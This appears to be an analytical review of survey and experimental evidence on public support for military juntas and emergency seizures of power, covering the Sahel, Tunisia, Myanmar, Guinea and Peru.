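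These results are consistent with the sanctions having backfired, but they don't show it, because there is no comparable figure from just before the sanctions and people had other reasons to resent ECOWAS. Yekple and Mitkov argue that regional organizations punished soldiers for coups while tolerating elected leaders who rewrote constitutions to stay in power. Someone who disliked ECOWAS for this double standard would give the same answers as someone whose business had suffered from the embargo.

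#### Control of the media

The juntas also influence what people hear. According to Yekple and Mitkov, journalists in Mali face harassment and intimidation, and Burkina Faso's junta has cracked down on critical media. This could explain why so many Malians thought the government was handling the conflict well even though the number of violent incidents was about the same. It would also fit the regional pattern, because people in the south depend on the news to learn about fighting in the north, while northerners can see it for themselves.

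Media control explains other changes less well. The share of Malians who often feared crime in their homes fell sharply between 2020 and 2022, and people don't usually rely on the media to judge how safe they feel at home. Some of the improvement may have been real, at least in the south. Relief after a long political crisis could also have made people judge almost everything more favorably, as it seems to have done in Egypt.

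Of these explanations, anger at the civilian governments' record has the most evidence behind it, because it was visible in the protests against Keïta before the coup. The ECOWAS sanctions, friendly news coverage and hostility to France could all have made the juntas more popular afterwards, but nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed.

### Whom do the polls miss?

Interviewers can't safely work in many of the areas that armed groups control or threaten. In Mali, leaving out these areas probably makes the government look more popular than it is, since the northerners Afrobarometer did reach were much less satisfied than other Malians with the government's handling of the war.

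How much this matters depends on how many people the survey misses. Suppose 90% of the people interviewed approve of a junta, but interviewers can't reach a tenth of the adult population, and only 30% approve there. True approval would be:

(0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 84%.

If the survey missed a third of the population instead, the figure would be 70%. Missing areas could therefore reduce an overwhelming majority to a large one, but they could hardly eliminate the majority unless the survey missed most of the country. The same arithmetic applies to Mali-Mètre's figure of nine in ten.

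National surveys also miss people who have fled the country and critics in prison. These groups are a small share of the population but probably among the juntas' strongest opponents.

### Do people have reason to hide their views?

People living under these military governments clearly have reason to fear criticizing them. Mali has banned opposition protests. In Burkina Faso, Yekple and Mitkov report, the junta has abducted and detained opposition figures and forced critics into the army. In Niger and Guinea, the authorities have cracked down on dissent and pro-democracy activism. Anyone who knows about these cases might decide that praising the army is the safest answer to give a pollster.

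People may be especially careful if they think the government sent the interviewer. Afrobarometer is independent, but according to its 2024 report, it relies on national statistical agencies for census data and maps, and in many countries its local partner needs a government permit. A villager who sees the permit could reasonably conclude that the answers will go back to the state. In a few countries, Afrobarometer's partners have suffered political reprisals.

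Researchers can look for signs that fear affects answers by asking people at the end of an interview who they think is behind the survey, then comparing the answers of those who say the government with everyone else's. If those who name the government report more trust in the president, fear is one explanation. But the two groups may also differ in education or in their existing views of the state. People who like the government may be quicker to assume that the interviewer works for it. The evidence for fear is stronger if the gap appears on questions about the president but not on harmless ones, and if it is wider under repressive governments.

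Research outside the Sahel suggests that depending on the state and fearing punishment both affect how people answer pollsters. In Egypt, government employees overstated their support for President Sisi. In Colombia, fear of punishment may have led people to overstate their support for the army's campaign against insurgents.

Malians seem to have felt safe making some criticisms to pollsters. Afrobarometer's *Au Mali, les obstacles à l'accès à la justice persistent* (2026) reports that in late 2024 nearly half said judges make decisions under political influence rather than according to the law. And 41% agreed that ECOWAS took Mali's interests into account, although their government had denounced the organization and was leaving it. These answers make it unlikely that everyone was repeating the official line. But criticizing judges is less dangerous than criticizing the colonel who runs the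 country, so the answers don't show how many people were hiding their opinion of the junta.

### The Tunisian experiments

Kevin Koehler, Sharan Grewal and Holger Albrecht ran two list experiments in Tunisia to find out how many people hide a low opinion of the army (*Who fakes support for the military?*, 2022). Tunisia was then a democracy, and its people openly criticized the government and the police. The army was small and had played little part in politics. The researchers chose the country partly because they expected little false praise of the army there.

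In the summer of 2017, researchers surveyed 1,038 adults by telephone. They asked directly what kind of influence the military was having on the way things were going in Tunisia. About 77% said it was "somewhat good" or "very good", and only 11% were willing to criticize it.

For the list experiment, the researchers asked Tunisians how many institutions on a list had a good or very good influence. One group heard four: political parties, parliament, the police and the main trade union federation. The other group heard the same four plus the armed forces. The average counts were 1.31 and 1.68, which implied that 37% of Tunisians thought well of the army's influence, 40 percentage points below the share who said so when asked directly.

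Such a large gap could have been a fluke, so the researchers repeated the experiment face to face in September 2019. They changed the list because people who liked none of the other four institutions on the original would have revealed their view of the army by answering "one". The new list replaced the parties, parliament and police with an employers' union, the anti-corruption authority and the judiciary. The researchers also changed the direct question to ask how much people supported the military. The second experiment found an even larger gap.

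| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Support when asked directly | 77% | 95% |
| Average count without the army | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| Average count with the army | 1.68 | 2.34 |
| Support implied by the list | 37% | 44% |
| Gap | 40 points | 51 points |

#### Who exaggerated?

In 2017, 82% of people who had voted for one of the four governing parties praised the army when asked directly, but the list-based estimate of their true support was 30%. Among people who had voted for other parties, the figures were 75% and 43%. Government supporters were therefore more likely than opposition supporters to praise the army openly, even though fewer of them supported it privately.

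Koehler and colleagues think this was loyalty rather than fear. In their view, people whose party is in office feel they should speak well of the state and its institutions, including an army they may not much like.

They also tested whether supporters of Ennahda, the Islamist party in the government, were hiding their distrust of the army. These supporters had good reason to distrust soldiers and to keep quiet about it, because the army had long kept Islamists out of its officer corps and in 2013 they had watched Egypt's army overthrow President Morsi, a fellow Islamist. The gap between their direct and list answers was larger than any other group's, with 84% praising the army directly and only 17% doing so on the list. But once the researchers accounted for support for the governing parties in general, voting for Ennahda no longer made a statistically significant difference.

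The evidence that loyalty to the governing parties led people to exaggerate was weaker in 2019. Government supporters overstated their support for the army by 51 points and opposition supporters by 46. Loyalty may explain the difference between the two groups, but it can't explain most of the exaggeration.

#### How reliable is the gap?

In 2017, positive answers to the direct question included those calling the army's influence "somewhat good", while the list referred to a "good or very good" influence. Some people with a mildly positive opinion may have answered positively when asked directly but not counted the army on the list, which would make the gap look larger than it was.

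The 2019 wording had the opposite problem. The direct figure included only people who supported the military "a great deal" or "a lot", but the list counted anyone who supported it at all. This mismatch should have made the gap smaller, but the gap was larger than in 2017, so mismatched wording can't be the main explanation for both results.

A more serious possibility is lazy counting, in which some people answer "one" or "two" however long the list is. These people would add nothing to the difference between the groups even if they supported the army. About 54% of the army's supporters would have had to do this to produce the whole gap in 2019. That seems too many, but a smaller number could still have made the army look less popular than it was. Koehler and colleagues acknowledge that list experiments can fail among people with little schooling, but they point to Tunisia's literacy rate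 of 79% and to the similar results from two surveys.

Each estimate also has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, if the counts vary about as much as in most list experiments. The evidence that many Tunisians overstated their support for the army is strong, but it is much less certain whether they did so by 30 points or by 50.

### How much could a stated 80% shrink?

Suppose 80% of people in a country tell interviewers that they support the army. The simplest correction is to subtract the Tunisian gap, which leaves 40% using the 2017 result or 29% using the 2019 result. This assumes that the gap is the same size in every country, regardless of how many critics each country has who might hide their views.

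A better method is to estimate what share of critics pretend to be supporters. In 2017, the list implied that 63% of Tunisians didn't support the army, and the gap was 40 points, so 40 ÷ 63, or about 63.5%, of the critics pretended. If critics in the other country pretend at the same rate and nobody hides support, the stated figure consists of the true supporters, *s*, plus 63.5% of everyone else:

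*s* + 0.635 × (1 − *s*) = 0.80.

Solving for *s* gives about 0.45. True support would be 45%, and the other 35 points would come from people who were pretending.

The same method fails with the 2019 survey, in which about 91% of critics falsely claimed support (51 ÷ 56). At that rate, 91% of people would say they supported the army even if nobody did, so stated support could not be as low as 80%. The share of critics who hide their views must therefore vary between countries or questions, and it probably also varied between the two Tunisian surveys.

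This calculation can also test whether fear alone explains the change in Mali, where rejection of military rule fell from 70% to 18%. If Malians' real views hadn't changed, 52% of respondents would now have to be hiding their opposition. That is 74% of all opponents, which is higher than the Tunisian rate in 2017 but lower than the Tunisian rate in 2019, so fear alone is a possible explanation.

If only 36.5% of opponents spoke openly, as in 2017, the 18% who openly rejected military rule would imply true opposition of about 49%. That would still be at least 21 points lower than in 2020, when 70% openly rejected it, and the fall would be larger if some opponents were already hiding their views then. On these assumptions, many Malians did change their minds, but the country was about evenly divided over army rule rather than overwhelmingly in favor.

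### Why might Tunisia's figures not apply to the Sahel?

The Tunisian experiments measured support for the army as an institution, whereas Afrobarometer asks about military rule. Someone who feels obliged to praise soldiers who risk their lives may not feel obliged to say the army should run the country. In democratic Tunisia, people could praise the troops without endorsing a coup. Before Mali's coups, 70% of Malians rejected military rule, so there can't have been much pressure to endorse it then.

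The two questions are harder to separate under a junta, because criticizing army rule also means criticizing the people in power, which can lead to arrest. Fear is probably a much stronger reason for silence in Bamako or Ouagadougou than it was in Tunis in 2017, so the gap there could be larger than Tunisia's.

But people in parts of the Sahel also have reason to hide support for the government. In a village that jihadists visit at night, praising the army may be more dangerous than criticizing it. A national average could hide both kinds of false answer, a problem Hatz and Randahl warned of when groups conceal opposite views. If northerners in Mali were hiding support for the junta while southerners were hiding opposition, the true regional differences would be smaller than those in the survey, and a single national correction would make the northern figures less accurate.

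A list experiment would be harder to run in the Sahel than in Tunisia. Fewer people there have been to school, and more would struggle to keep count of a list read aloud. Simpler lists or pictures might help. The researchers would also need several thousand respondents to compare the capital, the government-held countryside and the contested areas. Splitting 1,200 people across these three areas and two experimental groups would leave only about 200 per group in each area.

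## Does describing a situation as a crisis make people more willing to accept a takeover?

It can, mainly when the crisis threatens people's physical safety. In a six-country experiment, people preferred a very safe country without free elections to a very dangerous one with them, but only by 5 percentage points. They would not give up elections to become richer. In Myanmar, reading about a severe pandemic weakened people's preference for elected government but did not make the junta more popular. The evidence that people will let their existing government take emergency measures is better than the evidence that they will accept a custodian who replaces it.

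### Abuse, incompetence and danger

A custodian can claim that the rulers are abusing their power, that they are incompetent, or that ordinary procedures can't deal with a coming danger. People may accept one of these claims and reject the others.

The abuse claim accuses the rulers of wrongdoing, such as rigging an election or stealing public money. Afrobarometer tests this claim in its question about accepting a takeover. Removing the rulers solves much of the problem, so a custodian who makes this claim has little excuse for staying in power long.

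Incompetent rulers may be honest, but they have failed to defeat an insurgency or keep the electricity running. Somebody else has to do it better, which could take years.

A leader who justifies a takeover by citing danger doesn't have to blame anyone. He only has to argue that courts, parliaments and elections are too slow for the emergency. A sitting president can argue this as easily as a general can, as President Fujimori did when he cited Peru's guerrilla war. The custodian usually decides when the danger has passed, so this justification sets no clear limit on how long he stays.

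Coup leaders often combine claims of abuse with claims of danger. In Guinea, Captain Moussa Dadis Camara announced a takeover on 23 December 2008, five hours after the announcement of President Lansana Conté's death. *Media Reports of Coup d'etat and Democratic Attitude in Neighboring Countries* (Osaki and Shoji, 2025) describes an interview two days later in which Camara said the coup was necessary to prevent political stagnation and to keep a rival from taking power, and accused Conté of corruption. The corruption charge is an abuse claim, although Conté was already dead. The stagnation charge is closer to a danger claim because it implies that the normal succession would have failed.

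Camara also promised an election within two years and said he would not stand. Although this sounded like a concession, it delayed the vote, which Guinea would have expected within 60 days of Conté's death had there been no coup. In 2009 he announced that he would run after all. Security forces killed at least 150 people when they suppressed the protests that followed.

Experiments on crisis and democracy mostly test the effects of dangers, such as a pandemic or terrorism, and of economic hardship. Economic hardship is the closest of these to the incompetence claim. Most of the evidence on abuse comes from ordinary surveys and from LAPOP's wording experiment, in which Americans recruited online considered corruption a much better reason for a coup than crime or unemployment.

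### A severe pandemic in Myanmar

Myanmar's army annulled an election in February 2021 and took power under a state of emergency. It justified this mainly as a response to abuse, alleging electoral fraud. Mon and Yamada tested whether a danger would make people more tolerant of the resulting government in *Do pandemics reduce support for democracy?*

In an online survey in June 2022, 756 people were asked to imagine the country in May 2023. Some read that the people had elected a new government, others that the current one was still in power. The text also said that either few or many people were suffering from COVID-19. Each respondent read one of the four combinations, chosen at random, and rated it on a five-point scale from "unfavourable" to "favourable".

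Restoring elections raised the chance of a "favourable" rating by 60 percentage points when the pandemic was mild, but by only 35 when it was severe. Mon and Yamada conclude that a worse pandemic weakens people's preference for democracy.

That could mean that some people turned to the junta in an emergency, but their results don't show this. The coefficients of their regression imply roughly the following shares of "favourable" ratings:

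| Government | Mild pandemic | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Newly elected | 72% | 33% |
| The current junta | 6% | 3% |

These estimates aren't adjusted for respondents' age, education and other characteristics, so the gaps of 67 and 30 points differ somewhat from the published 60 and 35. They still clearly show that a severe pandemic made both futures less attractive. The gap narrowed because ratings of the elected government started much higher and could fall further. Even in a severe pandemic, about ten times as many people gave the top rating to the elected government as to the other future.

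Mon and Yamada suggest that people value a government that can act quickly and forcefully in a pandemic. They checked this indirectly by dividing respondents by how they rated the army's handling of COVID-19. In a severe pandemic, elections raised the chance of a "favourable" rating by 24 percentage points among people less critical of the army's record and by 35 among those more critical. This fits their explanation, but people less critical of the army's health policy may simply dislike the army less.

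As Mon and Yamada acknowledge, respondents may also have assumed that restored elections meant the unrest had ended, although this was not in the scenarios. Some of their preference for elected government could therefore be a preference for peace.

About 78% of respondents had been to university, compared with 11% of the population, and 79% lived in cities, compared with 29%. Only 17% of the people contacted took part. All the respondents had also lived under this junta for sixteen months and had seen it struggle with the pandemic. A custodian with a better reputation, or one that had not yet had a chance to fail, might gain more from an emergency.

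Mon's *Do ongoing crises reduce support for democracy?* extends the experiment to Myanmar's longer crisis of military rule, armed conflict and poverty. The new scenarios vary the economy (good, unchanged or bad), the political situation (a stable civilian government, a quasi-civilian one or conditions like the present) and whether there is a competitive election. Mon predicts that support for democracy will be stronger under a stable civilian government than in the other two political situations, however the economy performs.

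This design includes economic hardship, which the pandemic study left out. But it still doesn't separate peace from civilian rule, because the civilian government in the scenarios is always stable. To find out whether people would accept soldiers who restored order, a researcher would also need to describe a stable military government and an unstable civilian one.

### Would people give up elections for safety or money?

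Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, ran a conjoint experiment with about 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Respondents saw three pairs of imaginary countries and from each pair chose the one where they would rather be born and grow up. The countries varied randomly in ten ways, including how leaders came to power, how safe the country was and how rich the respondent would be there.

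Safety and how leaders gained power mattered most. People were about 21 points less likely to choose a very dangerous country than a very safe one. They were 14 to 21 points less likely to choose a country whose leaders came to power through unfair elections, inheritance, a small unelected elite or military coups than one whose leaders came to power through free and fair elections.

Chu and colleagues then compared countries that had a democratic feature but a bad outcome with countries that had a good outcome but lacked the feature. A positive number in the table means people preferred the good outcome.

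| Democratic feature given up | To live in a very safe country instead of a very dangerous one | To be richer than most people instead of poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections | +5 points | −4 points |
| Freedom to speak and organize | +9 points | −1 point |
| A leader who must respect the legislature and courts | +15 points | +4 points |

The 5-point preference for safety over elections is small. For example, if people chose the dangerous democracy 45% of the times they saw it, they chose the safe country without elections 50% of the time. The preference also appeared only when the danger was extreme, since respondents preferred a "somewhat dangerous" country with free elections to any country without them, however safe.

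People who had said democracy was very important to them were about as willing as everyone else to trade it for safety, but less willing to trade it for wealth. Strong commitment to democracy expressed in an ordinary survey may therefore be little protection against a custodian who can convince people that their lives are at risk.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to self-coups. A president who overrides the legislature and the courts but keeps holding elections takes away the feature people gave up most readily, while soldiers who abolish elections take away the one they valued most.

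However, the experiment presented the outcome as a fact, so respondents didn't have to decide whether an unelected government would make the country safe. A real custodian can only promise safety, and some people won't believe him, which would lower acceptance of a real takeover. Respondents were also choosing a country to grow up in rather than judging a suspension of elections for a year or two. A short and credible time limit might raise acceptance.

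#### Danger or a high crime rate?

A much larger conjoint experiment, with 35,281 people in 32 countries, half of them autocracies, found that the amount of crime in a country had a very small, non-significant effect on whether respondents chose it. They were 16 points more likely to choose a country with free and fair elections than one without, and 15 points more likely to choose a prosperous country than one in economic hardship.

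Chu and colleagues think the wording may explain differences of this kind. Their respondents read that a country was "very dangerous", whereas a "crime rate" is more abstract. Their scale also had four levels of safety, and people gave up elections only to escape the least safe level. An experiment that contrasts only high and low crime could miss this.

If wording is the explanation, crisis framing may be powerful, since a politician can call the same streets high-crime or deadly. But neither experiment varied the wording at random. The samples also differed, and people in places where crime is common may be used to it.

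Chu and colleagues cite an analysis by Claassen and Magalhães of 91 democracies, in which people rated democracy less favorably and became less attached to it as violence between individuals increased. In the Americas, though, countries where people came to feel less safe did not become more accepting of coups. Violence may weaken people's loyalty to democracy without making them more willing to accept a military takeover.

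#### Hard times in Egypt and Morocco

In the 32-country experiment, respondents who were struggling financially gave the economy no more weight relative to democracy than comfortable respondents did. The experiment suggests that people care a great deal about economic hardship, but it doesn't show that hardship makes them stop wanting elections.

Ridge's *Democratic commitment in the Middle East* tested this more directly with 1,000 Egyptians in August 2019 and 991 Moroccans in January 2020. Participants chose between political systems that varied in their elections, barriers to political participation, role for religion, unemployment and provision of basic necessities. In both countries, people preferred multiparty elections to single-party elections, and single-party elections to none.

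People wanted jobs and welfare as well as elections, but their preference for elections was about as strong when unemployment was 14% as when it was 7%. It didn't depend on how well the state provided necessities either.

An unemployment rate of 14% is hardly an emergency in countries where the actual rates in 2019 were about 11% and 9%. A sudden economic collapse might have a larger effect. The experiment also left out security, the problem that mattered most to respondents in Chu and colleagues' study.

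These choices also do not predict how people would respond to a takeover. Most Egyptians backed President Morsi's removal in 2013 even though most also preferred elected government.

### Does news of a coup make people more open to one?

Osaki and Shoji studied an actual coup because experiments with imaginary countries can't show how people react when soldiers really take power. When Camara seized power in Guinea, Afrobarometer was already interviewing people in neighboring Mali and Liberia, so Osaki and Shoji could compare people interviewed just before the coup with people interviewed just after it.

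The method depends on the coup's timing being unrelated to the interview schedule, and nobody scheduling interviews in Mali could have known when Guinea's president would die. Malians interviewed on 21 December should therefore be much like those interviewed on 25 December, except that the second group could have heard about the coup. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the news is the likely reason.

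Osaki and Shoji used 1,898 interviews, 1,197 from about the nine days before the coup and 701 from about the nine days after. They measured support for democracy by combining answers to three questions: whether democracy is always preferable, whether the country should choose its leaders through elections, and whether the respondent approves of army rule.

Support for democracy was 0.228 standard deviations higher after the coup. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the original ranking to above about 59% of people. The shift was nearly 0.2 standard deviations in the first days and about 0.3 a week later. It was similar in both countries, and among people with and without a radio or television.

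People interviewed before the coup may differ from those interviewed after it, even though its date was accidental, because interviewers travel from one region to the next. If they had reached the regions most supportive of democracy last, measured support would have risen even without a coup. Osaki and Shoji therefore compared people within the same region. They also repeated the analysis without the regions where interviews took place entirely before or entirely after the coup, and the result held.

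Christmas came two days after the coup and could have affected people's answers. But the effect was at least as large in Mali, where few people are Christians, and accounting for religion changed little. Support for democracy had also not been rising in the days before Conté's death.

Osaki and Shoji's preferred explanation for this effect is that the news made people worry about a coup in their own country. They reached this explanation largely by ruling out others. For instance, people's expectations about the economy didn't change, so fear of economic trouble is an unlikely cause. The researchers didn't measure whether people thought a coup at home had become more likely.

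This is good evidence against the idea that one coup automatically makes the next more acceptable. Guinea's coup should have been especially likely to win admirers abroad, because it was custodial, bloodless and directed against an unpopular regime, and early news reports described Guineans as welcoming it.

It is weaker evidence of how people respond to a custodian in their own country, because Malians and Liberians had no grievance against Conté and Camara wasn't offering to solve their problems. The measure also concerned democracy and army rule in general, not the removal of an abusive president.

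The effect may not last long either, since the interviews ended about a week after the coup. Yekple and Mitkov count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, opposition to military rule fell by about ten points in Afrobarometer's surveys and then levelled off. It should have grown if each coup had produced a lasting rise in support for democracy. Other causes could have outweighed the effect of the news, but the effect wasn't strong enough to prevent the fall.

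#### Did the promise of elections help?

Malians and Liberians became more supportive of democracy after Camara's coup, even though he had promised elections. The promise may still have softened their reaction. To test this, researchers would need to compare people who heard the promise with similar people who heard about the coup without it.

Some Guineans seem to have cared about the promise. Osaki and Shoji quote a resident of Conakry, the capital, who told the BBC on the day of the coup that people were looking to the military because it had said it would consult civilians about an interim government until elections. But after 24 years of Conté, many people might have welcomed the end of his regime even without the promise.

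In *Beyond the façade of popular support?*, Osei and Sabbi use a pilot telephone survey to ask people in Niger and Gabon how they judge their military rulers' claims and what they expect about a return to civilian rule. These questions are more relevant here than a general question about democracy, because a promise to restore civilian rule can only reassure people who believe it.

### Do people want a custodian or a stronger government?

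Someone who thinks an emergency requires drastic action may still want the existing government to take it. The Asian Barometer, another cross-national survey, asked people in nine countries what would justify their government using emergency powers to limit rights, for example by imposing a curfew or censoring social media. Chu and colleagues compared the answers for a security crisis, an economic crisis that cost many jobs, and widespread corruption.

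In six of the nine countries, people considered a security crisis a better justification than either of the others. In Cambodia, Indonesia and the Philippines, an economic crisis was about as persuasive. On a scale from 1 ("not at all justified") to 4 ("very justified"), a security crisis averaged at least 2.5 in every country and close to 3 or higher in many.

Corruption was a less persuasive reason here than in LAPOP's experiment on coups. The countries and questions were different, but who receives the power may also matter. A government accused of corruption is a poor choice for extra powers to fight it, and in the Asian Barometer's question, the claim came from the president or prime minister. People may be readier to trust soldiers to fight corruption. With terrorism, they can support stronger powers without thinking that the government itself is the problem.

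Abuse claims may therefore help custodians who want to replace the government, while danger claims help the leaders already in office.

#### Soldiers on American streets

Even when the existing government is in charge, people accept force more in some emergencies than in others. For *I'm from the Government, and I'm Here to Help* (2024), Blankshain, Cohn and Lupton surveyed 1,241 Americans in July and August 2020, during the pandemic and protests over police violence. Each respondent judged three scenarios, which varied in the emergency, who responded to it, whether the responders were armed, and whether they distributed supplies or maintained order.

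Americans approved more of interventions after a hurricane than of interventions in protests or disease outbreaks. They were also more favorable to intervention against a terrorist threat than against protesters.

Sending "the military" rather than the police to a Black Lives Matter protest reduced approval by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale. At a protest against pandemic restrictions, it reduced approval by 0.55 points. But in a disease outbreak, using active-duty soldiers rather than police raised approval by 0.42 points.

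Weapons made people less favorable in most emergencies:

| Emergency | Change in approval when the responders were armed |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | −0.62 points |
| Disease outbreak | −0.58 points |
| Protest against pandemic restrictions | −0.46 points |
| Black Lives Matter protest | No significant change |
| Threat of terrorist car bombs | +0.39 points |

People also preferred soldiers and police who distributed supplies after a hurricane or during an outbreak over those who maintained order. They may think an epidemic justifies help from the army but not control by it. An army that used a pandemic to justify taking power would go far beyond what these respondents were willing to accept.

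In all of these scenarios, the president, a governor or a mayor had sent the responders. People who approve of armed soldiers during a terrorist threat therefore wouldn't necessarily approve of soldiers who remove the president. The results also may not apply to other regions. Blankshain and colleagues note that Latin Americans generally support using the army for policing and think it more effective than the police.

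#### When the state looks like the threat

In a 2019 vignette experiment with 1,080 people in two Indian states affected by armed insurgency, violent threats from groups outside the state made respondents more willing to accept limits on civil and political rights. Reminders of a heavy military presence made people from politically marginalized groups less willing to accept such limits, but had no such effect on others.

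A custodian who cites an insurgency draws attention to the threat from the insurgents and also to the threat from the soldiers he has to put in charge of fighting them. People may think mainly of the insurgents if they expect the soldiers to protect them, but those with reason to fear the army may think first of the soldiers.

In vignette experiments with 5,008 people in the United States and Poland, respondents were also more tolerant of a plan to take control of election results or the media when their own party proposed it. A sitting president already has a party whose voters are inclined to believe him, while an army that removes him has to overcome their loyalty.

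Leaders in office often gain support early in a crisis, an effect political scientists call "rallying around the flag". Mon and Yamada note that President George W. Bush's approval rose by 40 points after the attacks of September 2001, and that many leaders became more popular in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Mon and Yamada expected no such benefit for Myanmar's junta, because it took power almost a year after the pandemic began.

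A sudden danger is therefore probably more useful to a president planning a self-coup than to officers planning to overthrow him. He can present himself as the leader people are rallying around. He also wants to override the legislature and courts, the part of democracy that people in Chu and colleagues' experiment gave up most easily for safety. But these surges in support usually last only weeks or months. During the pandemic, leaders kept their new popularity for longer only where the government handled the outbreak well.

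## Why do publics back some emergency seizures and resist others?

The main difference is probably how popular those seizing power are compared with the politicians they move against. When Peru's president closed Congress in 1992 and Tunisia's suspended parliament in 2021, most people preferred the president to the politicians he was removing. In Myanmar in 2021 and South Korea in 2024, those who tried to take power were much less popular than the elected politicians they targeted. Peruvians and Tunisians also experienced the emergency in their daily lives, while most people in Myanmar and South Korea had little reason to believe the claimed emergency was real.

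### Peru, April 1992

On 5 April 1992 President Fujimori dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and began to purge the courts. He accused Congress of blocking economic reform and hampering the campaign against terrorism and drug trafficking, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994).

People in Lima knew about the terrorism from experience. Political violence had killed 3,180 Peruvians the year before, and almost 40% of the terrorist attacks since January had been in the capital. Inflation had reached 7,650% in 1990. Palmer (1992) notes in *Perú 1992* that it fell below 140% in 1991, which may have persuaded people that Fujimori got results.

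Peru's Congress had a much worse reputation than President Fujimori did. *Democracia autoritaria* (Pérez Crespo, 2010) collects polls by the Peruvian firm Apoyo. In December 1991, 58% of people in Lima said the president was doing well against the guerrillas, while 67% said Congress was doing badly. In March 1992, 53% approved of Fujimori. His party held only 46 of the 242 seats in Congress, so he could attack it without attacking his own side.

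Apoyo polled Lima within 48 hours of the coup and found that 71% approved of dissolving Congress and 89% of restructuring the courts, according to Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022). In a national Apoyo poll dated 11 April, 80% approved of the dissolution. Fujimori's approval in Lima rose 28 points to 81%, although another pollster, Manuel Torrado, measured a rise of only 15 points, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's Fujimori Confounds Expectations by Retaining Popular Support After Coup* (1992). Infobae and Pérez Crespo don't give sample sizes, but sampling error could hardly make minority support look like 80%.

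Fear may have raised these figures somewhat. Soldiers had put congressional leaders under house arrest and shut a radio station that broadcast a call for civil disobedience. But people were soon willing to tell pollsters they were unhappy. Balbi (1992), in *Perú. El golpe y los problemas de la transición a la democracia*, reports that support fell to about 60% at the end of June, as guerrillas set off huge car bombs in Lima and the promised firm hand made no visible difference. People disagreed with the government most over its handling of the guerrillas, the problem Fujimori had used to justify the coup.

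Resistance was weak. Crowds attended rallies for Fujimori across the country. The deposed members of Congress swore in his vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful president, but they found few followers, and 60% in Lima disagreed with the swearing-in. Balbi describes the public's acceptance as both enthusiastic and passive.

Most Peruvians seem to have accepted Fujimori's coup as a temporary measure. According to Torres (2012), in *Popularidad del autogolpe*, later polls showed that people approved on the understanding that elections for a constituent assembly would follow immediately. The Christian Science Monitor's *Peruvian Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup* reports a poll, taken about three weeks after the coup, in which 90% wanted a return to constitutional rule. People in Lima were more likely to call the break with the constitution democratic (51%) than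 dictatorial (33%).

Fujimori's first speech set no deadline. A week later he promised a plebiscite within six months but said he would stay until his term ended in July 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fujimori to Put His Plans Before Voters* (1992). In Balbi's view, the strongest pressure for a return to democracy came from the Organization of American States and foreign lenders. The public wanted constitutional rule back but did little to make the president restore it.

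Twenty years after the 1992 coup, 47% of Peruvians called it necessary, but only 37% said they would approve of it if they were back in that year. Torres suspects that many credit the coup with ending hyperinflation and terrorism. He points out that the government beat hyperinflation while the old Congress was still sitting, and that ordinary undercover police work led to the capture of the guerrilla leaders.

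### Tunisia, July 2021

On 25 July 2021, Tunisian President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for 30 days and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. He said he was acting to "restore social peace and save the state" (The National, *Kais Saied's narrow window of opportunity*, 2021). Less than 7% of the population had been vaccinated against COVID-19, and the economy was in deep trouble. Thousands of people had just demonstrated against parliament in a dozen cities (Aliriza, *Why many Tunisians are celebrating President Saied's decision*, 2021).

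Saied belonged to no party and had won the 2019 presidential runoff with about 73% of the vote. Many Tunisians blamed parliament for corruption and constant quarrels. In The Independent's *Poll shows strong support for Tunisian president despite turmoil*, a wedding cook in a working-class suburb of Tunis said that members of parliament fought and stole people's money, and that she just wanted Saied to rule.

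The first poll came from the Tunisian firm Emrhod Consulting, which interviewed 900 people from 26 to 28 July. Some 87% supported the president's actions and 3% opposed them. But Zoja (2021), in *Saïed had Carefully Paved the Way for the Suspension of Democracy*, points out that 42% were worried about the country's future, so at least 29% must have been both supportive and worried.

Saied extended the suspension of Tunisia's parliament indefinitely in August and announced in September that he would rule by decree. By November, satisfaction with him had fallen ten points to 72%, according to The National's *Saied's popularity slips as fears over Tunisia's economy grow* (2021). The president of Emrhod, the polling firm, blamed the economy rather than the loss of parliament, and 79% of respondents said they would still vote for Saied.

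#### How many Tunisians hid their opposition?

Inkyfada, a Tunisian news site, reports that a household survey in early 2022 found that almost 90% of respondents approved of closing parliament, and that Saied's popularity later fell to about 60%. By then the authorities were prosecuting people for criticizing the state. Amr Yakout and Robert Kubinec therefore ran an online survey of 830 Tunisians that let half of them answer without revealing their opinion.

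Their method, called randomized response, paired a harmless statement ("My mother's birth date is in January, February or March") with a sensitive one ("I oppose President Kais Saied's moves"). Respondents said only whether exactly one statement was true, or else both or neither. About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so 25% of Saied's opponents should answer "both or neither", compared with 75% of everyone else. If *p* is the share who oppose him and *b* is the share who answer "both or neither", then:

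*b* = 0.25*p* + 0.75(1 − *p*), so *p* = (0.75 − *b*) ÷ 0.5.

An estimated 50% opposed Saied's moves, with a range of 40% to 60%. When the other half of the sample was asked directly, only 30% or 32% said they did (Inkyfada gives both figures). Yakout and Kubinec conclude that about 20% of Tunisians were hiding their opposition.

The formula also gives 50% if everyone picks an answer at random, because *b* is then 0.5. The question is confusing, and some people probably did guess. If 32% really opposed Saied and nobody lied, about 45% of respondents would have had to guess to raise the estimate to 40%, the bottom of the range. That is a lot of guessing, and pure guessing wouldn't explain why men were about ten points more likely than women to oppose Saied. Some Tunisians probably were hiding their views, but the figure of one in five is much less certain than it looks.

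#### Turnout after 2021

Official results show how many people were willing to vote for what Saied was building:

| Vote | Turnout | Votes for Saied or his constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential runoff, October 2019 | 55% | 2.8 million |
| Constitutional referendum, July 2022 | 31% | 2.6 million |
| Parliamentary election, first round, December 2022 | 11% | Not applicable |
| Presidential election, October 2024 | 29% | 2.4 million |

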